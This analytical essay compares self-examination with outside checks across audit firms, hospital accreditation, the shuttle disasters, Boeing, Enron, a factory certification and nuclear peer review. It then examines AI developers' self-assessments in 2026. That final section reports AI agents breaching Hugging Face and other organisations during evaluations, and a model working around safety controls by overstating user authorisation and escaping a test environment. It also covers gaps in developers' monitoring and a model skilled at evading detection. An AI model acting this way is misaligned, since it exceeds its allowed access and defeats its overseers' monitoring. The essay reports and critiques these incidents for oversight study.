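Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts need scrutiny, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. The firms know their clients well, so their assessments could direct inspectors to real problems. But a firm that had overlooked a risk would not point inspectors towards it, and one that wanted to hide a risk would have a new way to do so. In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule requiring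 the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026).

### Hospitals that pay for accreditation

American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, can pay a private organisation to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared how patients fared at 3,337 accredited hospitals and at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had inspected.

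| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, 15 medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, six types of surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in readmissions for medical conditions met the standard for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. The difference in deaths from medical conditions came close, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, so the study does not rule out a small benefit. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those that had used other accreditors.

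Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and this study could not assign them at random. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and were expected to have better outcomes (Advisory Board, 2018). If that advantage affected the comparison, it should have made accreditation look better than it was, which makes the small differences even weaker evidence of its value.

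The study compared hospitals examined by bodies they choose and pay with hospitals examined by government inspectors, and found little difference between the two groups. It is sometimes taken to show that outside examination doesn't help hospitals, but because an outside body had examined both groups, the result would look the same if both kinds of examination worked equally well or if neither worked.

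Pellegrini (2019) criticised the study for measuring outcomes that accreditation is not mainly designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 published articles on accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four were negative. The count doesn't settle whether accreditation works. If most of those articles compared hospitals that had sought accreditation with hospitals that had not, they could share the same bias, and researchers may also have been less likely to publish disappointing results. Pellegrini is right that a study should measure what an examination is meant to change, but patients may still question the purpose of accreditation if it makes no noticeable difference to their survival.

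Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted to the same hospitals at different times, rather than hospitals that had chosen different examiners. The study covered 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission visited without warning between 2008 and 2012. About 7.0 per cent of patients admitted during the week of the visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.2 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death in every 800 admissions.

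The improvement did not last after the inspectors left. Staff may have been more careful while being watched, though the study can't show what they did differently. Lam and colleagues' comparison would not have detected an effect like this, because state inspectors visit hospitals too.

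## What accident and fraud inquiries found about internal and outside judgement

Statistical studies can show that an examiner missed a problem, but they rarely show what people inside the organisation knew at the time. After a disaster, investigators can demand internal memos and question managers under oath. Their reports are often the best record of how an organisation came to accept a risk.

### The seals on Challenger's boosters

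On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the fault to 1977. In a pressure test that year, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement mattered. In 1980 a review committee set up by NASA asked for full-scale motor firings at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA replied that the existing tests were enough, and the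 committee approved the motor that September.

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. After it burned one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, NASA and Thiokol kept flying and calculated how much damage a ring could take. In March 1984 Marshall told senior officials that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches, and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test. That left a margin of about 5 per cent. Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later cited tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. But in April 1985 a ring in another of the booster's joints lost 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070 inches.

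Marshall then placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. The officials responsible for the final launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the launch pad. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below that. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by keeping to its recommendation.

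Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk among themselves for half an hour. According to the Rogers Commission, one of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

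Lund said that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its engineers felt they had to prove that the joint would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

The managers compared the temperatures only of flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern, although data on the undamaged flights were available. Including these would have shown damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones.

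Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the conference call the night before Challenger's launch. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware, so he worked for the person he was supposed to check. NASA also had an outside safety panel, which Congress had established after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel was independent, but it had a wide remit and at most nine members, and the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint that failed.

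### Foam on Columbia

On February 1, 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and broken a hole in the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing from the inside.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes another hazard that NASA had come to accept. Most flights had shed foam, and among flights with visible evidence, about one in ten had lost foam from the same part of the tank as Columbia's last flight. Two flights before that one, a piece hit a booster. Managers approved the next flight by restating earlier assessments, and did not discuss the strike in the review before Columbia flew. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasoning behind that approval and called it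 "lousy" in an email.

Engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove there was a danger, much as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986, without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. Their slide mentioned the difference in size only at the bottom, under a title that made the analysis sound cautious.

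Foam was also one of thousands of hazards. NASA tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 per cent. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Outside reviewers had warned NASA in 1988 that the reasons for keeping such items seemed biased towards proving the design safe. About ten years later another team urged NASA to restore independent oversight by its safety staff, but neither team could make NASA correct the weakness it had found.

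The Board therefore proposed an independent technical authority inside NASA. Under the recommendation, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, this body alone would grant waivers from technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters, not the shuttle programme, would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said in a report by Warwick.

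Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on his own boosters. But the authority would still belong to NASA, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the constraints on the whole agency. The power to refuse a waiver also helps only if whoever holds it sees a reason to use it. NASA already had safety staff in 2003, and the Board criticised them for their silence.

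### Did NASA's managers drift or gamble?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's documents and the Commission's interviews. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she called the process she found the "normalization of deviance". NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises it as a gradual redefinition of the abnormal as normal. Each time a shuttle came home safely with a damaged O-ring, engineers came to expect a little more damage and judged the next flight by the looser standard. Poor communication between layers of management, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", kept the pattern from people who might have objected.

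The rival view is that managers knew the danger and gambled. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission decided that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The words in brackets leave open whether the managers did know. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe flight persuaded people that they could lower their standards a little.

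Several facts support Vaughan. The Rogers Commission itself found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe the O-ring damage was critical. The managers presented written calculations in formal reviews, which people hiding a known danger might have avoided. The day before the accident, NASA called off a launch because of crosswinds. Managers willing to risk the crew's lives for the schedule might have argued about the wind too. However, the launch rules did not include the engineers' 53°F limit for the O-rings, so managers had more room to argue about cold.

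Other facts fit her account less well. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing warned that cold made leaks past the O-rings more likely. The top-level review later received a one-page version that did not mention temperature. A manager who thought the problem was settled might have cut the warning, but so might one who wanted to avoid questions. Gradual drift also does not easily explain the evening before the launch. The forecast temperature was far outside NASA's experience, and the engineers said so plainly before their managers overruled them.

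The managers most likely underestimated the danger sincerely for years, then on the evening before the launch knowingly overrode a warning about a risk they still thought was small. Punishing lying would have done little about the years of sincere error. Requiring engineers' objections to reach the officials who approve a launch would have helped with both the error and the override. The launch director told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had known about Thiokol's temperature limit.

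Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the accident with Challenger, so the chapter is not an independent test of her theory, although the report is often cited as confirming it. She found the resemblance striking and describes both accidents as a "gradual slide". The refusal to take pictures and the "lousy" justification are better evidence because they don't depend on her interpretation.

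### Boeing staff who certified for the regulator

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, must approve every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing continued to pay these authorised representatives while they acted for the regulator.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

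*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) shows that people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem early. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, which it could.

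Boeing had reasons to treat MCAS as a minor change. Airlines wanted to avoid costly simulator training for pilots who already flew older 737s, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary. Staff warned in the minutes of a 2013 meeting that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They therefore planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the authorised representatives agreed.

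Several representatives also knew about the 2012 test, and none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In DeAngelo's terms, they were likely to discover a problem but much less likely to report it. The FAA's own specialists had no sales to protect, but they were less able to discover problems because they depended on Boeing for much of what they knew. FAA managers also sometimes overruled them after Boeing objected.

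After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

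The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and its evidence does not settle who meant to deceive. The clearest example is Mark Forkner, a senior Boeing pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When he learned in 2016 that the software worked over a wider range of speeds than he had thought, he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had still given the FAA false information, whatever Forkner believed at the time.

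### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Arthur Andersen, unlike Boeing's representatives, was a separate firm from the company it examined. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed its aggressive accounting and the possibility of fees reaching $100 million a year, and decided to keep Enron.

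A committee of Enron's directors, led by William Powers, investigated the company's collapse and reported in February 2002. It found that Andersen, Enron's auditor, had charged $5.7 million for advice on Enron's dealings with partnerships run or controlled by Enron employees. Enron used these partnerships to hide losses and debts, and Andersen then audited accounts that depended on its own advice. The committee had a motive to blame Andersen, because Enron's directors had also approved many of the arrangements.

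In 1997 Andersen's staff found $51 million of errors that Enron should have corrected. Enron, which reported a profit of $105 million that year, refused to correct them, but Andersen signed the accounts on the ground that the errors were immaterial. This looks like an early step in the series of small compromises that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suspected. Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's Professional Standards Group, later objected to some of the accounting for the partnerships. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its Enron work in March 2001.

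DeAngelo's argument that a large auditor has too much to lose did not hold at Andersen, where the people who made the decisions had far more at stake in keeping Enron than the firm did. Enron was the main account of David Duncan, the partner in charge, and one of the Houston office's most valuable clients, but its fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The scandal destroyed the firm. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice, too late to save it.

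The case can't show whether the consulting fees corrupted the audit, because the audit fee alone was large enough to tempt Andersen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act nevertheless banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, including health and safety. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, reported that the fire trapped workers in a building with barred windows and only one open exit.

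Social Accountability International owned the standard, and a related body accredited the firms that could certify factories. One of these firms, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate on August 20, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). The Express Tribune reported that RINA says it sent subcontractors to inspect the factory. Each organisation could rely on the one below it, and a buyer could not tell from the certificate how thoroughly anyone had checked the exits.

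KiK, a German discount retailer that bought about 80 per cent of the factory's output, had commissioned its own checks. KiK says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". More audits don't help much if each repeats the same mistake or if the factory learns what inspectors look for.

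RINA maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of its audit, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. Some hazards could have changed in that time, since a manager can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again the next day, but a change in the building's layout is much less plausible. Even if RINA is right, a certificate based on one visit gives workers little protection for the rest of the year.

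In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire. It sentenced two men to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison, while the owners went free. The finding of arson does not clear the inspectors, because a building needs usable exits however a fire starts. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* argues that the certificate had removed any incentive for the owners or KiK to make the factory safer. The group is not neutral, since it wants companies to bear more legal responsibility for their suppliers, but a false assurance can be worse than none if a buyer stops asking questions because of it.

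### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear plants also pay for their own inspections, and many observers think these work well. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams to each plant that include experienced staff from other plants. The teams watch operators at work, interview them and read internal records, then rate the plant and give their findings to its management.

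The plants' owners fund and run INPO, which would normally make its independence doubtful, but the Price-Anderson Act gives them a reason to want strict inspections. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor must help pay through what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls retrospective premiums. The maximum premium is now more than $150 million per reactor.

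Suppose that carelessness at one plant raises the chance of a major accident by 1 in 1,000 a year, and that the owners of 90 other reactors would each owe $150 million after one. The carelessness costs the other owners an expected $13.5 million a year, but adds only $150,000 to the careless plant's own expected premium. (The plant might also lose its reactor, but it would face that loss under any insurance system.) The other owners therefore have good reason to send inspectors who find faults. They would also suffer if an accident turned the public against nuclear power, which is why the political scientist Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other*.

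A plant would find it hard to dismiss INPO. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much better of INPO than of the NRC, says membership is voluntary in theory but a plant could hardly get insurance without it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. INPO reveals plants' scores at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so a manager with a poor rating has to face his peers. In terms of the worked example of a paid auditor, the chance of dismissal is close to zero, and the inspectors' employers bear some of the losses if the inspectors stay silent about a problem. Andersen's partners and RINA's inspectors had no such stake in the clients they examined.

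Even so, INPO's pressure can work slowly. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO had been privately criticising the plant's management for years. In early 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO's president sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. In this case INPO helped to remove managers, but only after the regulator had acted.

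INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. It argues that staff would be less candid if anyone could read what they told inspectors, and that plants would resist criticism that might reach newspapers or lawyers. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, had requested. Critics object that people who live near a plant can't find out what INPO's inspectors think of it. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether INPO is strict. The owners' shared interest gives them a reason to find faults but also to keep them quiet, since bad news about one plant can hurt them all.

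In 1990 two members of Congress asked for a review of how the NRC worked with INPO, which led to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The NRC and INPO remain close, and jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the official account of American nuclear safety for an international review. INPO's inspections supplement the work of the NRC, which can demand records and shut a plant without the industry's consent.

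Rees considers self-regulation in the industry a surprising success. Nuclear plants became more reliable after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Inspectors from the same industry may also share its blind spots. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time.

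### What inquiries leave out

Disaster inquiries examine only the cases that ended badly, just as the Challenger managers compared only the flights with damage. Investigators find overruled engineers, repeated waivers or an auditor with large consulting fees, but they don't count the organisations that had the same problems and came to no harm. Engineers may also have raised serious concerns before flights that landed safely, but no commission held hearings on those flights. Inquiries can therefore show how a warning failed to prevent a disaster, but not how often such warnings are right.

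Knowing the outcome also makes the important evidence look more obvious than it was. Wiley Bunn, who was responsible for quality at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that the O-ring data "just jumps off the page at you" once someone assembles it, but nobody had done so before the accident. The foam that destroyed Columbia now stands out from the thousands of other hazards NASA had recorded, but a manager in 2002 would have had to pick it out without knowing what it would cause. The Rogers Commission declined to blame the outside safety panel for missing an accident that was "clearly probable" only in hindsight.

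Successful checks leave much less evidence than failed ones. If an INPO team persuades a plant to replace a worn valve, nobody can point to the accident this prevented. The crosswind that delayed Challenger's launch by a day is in the record only because the shuttle exploded the next day. Investigations of near misses such as Davis-Besse help, but they also start from a failed check.

Inquiries can't easily show whether their recommendations worked. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after the Columbia accident. Even if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

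## What AI developers' assessments of themselves have shown

AI developers publish much of their reasoning about risk when they release a model, so outsiders can read it without waiting for an accident inquiry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both write long assessments of their own products. Both had serious incidents in 2026, so readers can compare what the companies believed about their models with what the models did.

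### How Anthropic graded one of its models

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions shows how much of the process the company controls.

Anthropic wrote its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, with help from outside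 specialists, and judged the results. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The evidence on CB-2 left a lot of room for judgement. Biologists who tested how much the model could help with weapons gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert.

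In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. The teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than those with general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

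Anthropic decided that the model couldn't stand in for scarce experts, the capability CB-2 covers, because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. A reader could take the exercise as a sign that it can, but Anthropic's reading is defensible. The specialists in the exercise were not necessarily among the world's best, and protecting a crop is a different task from designing a weapon. All five teams also used the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how much it had contributed. Anthropic said it held its judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the extra biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

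Anthropic also had to judge which of its tests were reliable. A version of the model without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called this result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. If a company finds more fault with alarming tests than with reassuring ones, its conclusions will be too favourable even if every criticism is fair. However, Anthropic also questioned a reassuring result. It plans to drop a biology test on which the model did rather badly, because it doubts that the scores are a good measure of real ability.

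Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes several findings that a company would rather not publish. The model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision, rather than the staff who check these judgements. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that one team evaluated the model, a second criticised the first team's work, and the result went to an officer responsible for the scaling policy and then to the chief executive. At Arthur Andersen, too, senior managers could overrule an internal group that objected to a decision.

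### A standard that the company can rewrite

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

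Anthropic's reason was that if the most careful developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and the world might be no safer. This is a serious argument, and a critic with no stake in Anthropic could make it. But it works only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which is itself a self-assessment. An earlier Anthropic risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, has a chapter on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer, and few companies could conclude in such a chapter that they ought to close.

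Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so he thinks relying on it means trusting the company. He also notes that people had made important decisions based on the old promises. The new policy does add regular risk reports, a published plan for safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board or the trust that oversees the company can block a big advance in capabilities.

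In version 3.3 of the RSP, Anthropic also changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* explains that a model used to reach this threshold if it could significantly help people trying to develop such weapons. Under the new wording, it has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a revision in the RSP but a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

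In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under its old wording.

Anthropic justifies the new threshold by arguing that a shortage of rare experts is the main barrier to developing a new weapon. Mowshowitz argues instead that many smaller barriers add up, so a model that lowers several of them could be dangerous without matching any world-leading expert. Neither side can easily test its view.

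AI developers need to be able to revise their thresholds, because the early ones were guesses about technology they barely understood. But having reasons for a revision doesn't make it sound. NASA engineers also had reasons each time they accepted a little more damage to the shuttle's O-rings. A developer could make honest learning easier to recognise by reporting each model's result against both the old and new thresholds for a year or two, so that readers could see whether the change had altered a verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, at least makes the company's revisions easier to find by listing them in a separate section, including a new threshold for the automation of AI research.

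The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

### Admitting to commercial pressure

Insiders have warned about the pressure of profit for years. In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members who had voted to remove its chief executive, wrote in The Economist that they did not believe self-governance could reliably withstand that pressure. They were well informed from their time on the board, but they were not neutral, because they had lost a bitter fight with the company's management.

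In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most powerful models, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal depended on several well-funded companies in different countries stopping at once, under terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

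In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that he thinks AI should develop at a rate that lets safety practices stay ahead of what the models can do, and that he also wants to remain competitive with China. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described as "the new leading model". The release could be consistent with the essay if Anthropic believed its safety practices were far enough ahead. But without a measure of how far ahead they must be, it is hard to say what kind of release would break the principle.

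These statements acknowledge that an incentive exists but don't show how much it has changed any particular judgement, such as Anthropic's decision to call a test result inconclusive.

Someone could measure the effect, as Behn and colleagues did for German banks. A developer could give the same test results to two groups of experts, telling one that the model was the company's own and about to go on sale, and the other that it was a competitor's. If the first group rated the model safer, the difference would estimate the bias.

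### Measures that a company rates itself

Developers worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because models could then improve faster than people can make them safe. Under Anthropic's policy, Mythos 5.1 would have reached the threshold for this risk if it could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and thought the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

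Mowshowitz writes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not use its usual methods to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the next safety level for automated research, so it relied on a survey of its own employees. In July, in *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that models had reached the top of the scale on the autonomy tests and that Anthropic showed no sign of replacing those tests. The surveyed employees probably know better than anyone how useful the model is in their work, but they work for a company that wants to release it. If the introspection illusion affects them as it does other people, they would not notice whether the company's interest had influenced their answers.

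In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

The claims that Claude leads 26 per cent of the research and that it hasn't doubled the pace of research are compatible, though this doesn't show that either is accurate. If the 26 per cent refers to working time, and Claude now does all of that work instantly, the other 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach double the old pace, the remaining work would also have to go about one and a half times as fast.

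It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the index to err high or low. A high figure might impress investors, while a low one would keep the company further from its own threshold. It would help if people who hadn't seen the models' ratings graded a random sample of the same work, and Anthropic published how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

Anthropic also asks Claude to review its assessments, and both the August risk report and the system card for Fable 5.1 include such a review. A model may catch errors that tired employees miss, and asking it takes little effort. But Anthropic is also assessing whether its models might secretly work against it. Claude's review would be least reliable in that case, when the company would most need it.

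Outside testers have made some limited checks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### Who noticed first

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of the models' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents, models that act with little supervision, had probably carried it out. OpenAI explained this in a technical report the following month.

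OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, helps explain the delay. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its employees' use of its models and on its most advanced training runs because it considered these the riskiest activities. Its monitoring did not cover every training run or every other use in which a model could operate tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which was outside both priorities.

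OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its commercial products and said it believed they would have prevented the attack. Even if that's right, the company had stronger safeguards on customers' use of its models than on its own. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all training and evaluations that involve tools, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. It estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

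Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company said it had judged an earlier model, Fable 5, to pose "very low" alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions. It added that Opus 5 showed no new cause for concern. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By September 1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

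The dates don't show when Anthropic's staff learned of the breaches. If they knew on July 24, the company misreported by publishing a reassuring verdict while holding back evidence against it. If they didn't, it had honestly failed to notice breaches that began up to three months earlier.

The new verdict is also hard to check. "Low" and "very low" have no numbers attached, unlike a bank's estimate of the chance of default. Two people could agree about all the evidence and still choose different words, and only a catastrophe could clearly show that either was wrong.

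In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. The public again learned of the events after a delay.

Developers catch some problems themselves. When Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model had worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. An outside tester, rather than Anthropic, noticed the model getting out of a restricted test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity but still published it.

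Neither company knows how many incidents it has missed. As with pilots' voluntary reports, a short list of incidents can mean that little is going wrong or that few problems are being recorded.

### Unwelcome verdicts and delayed models

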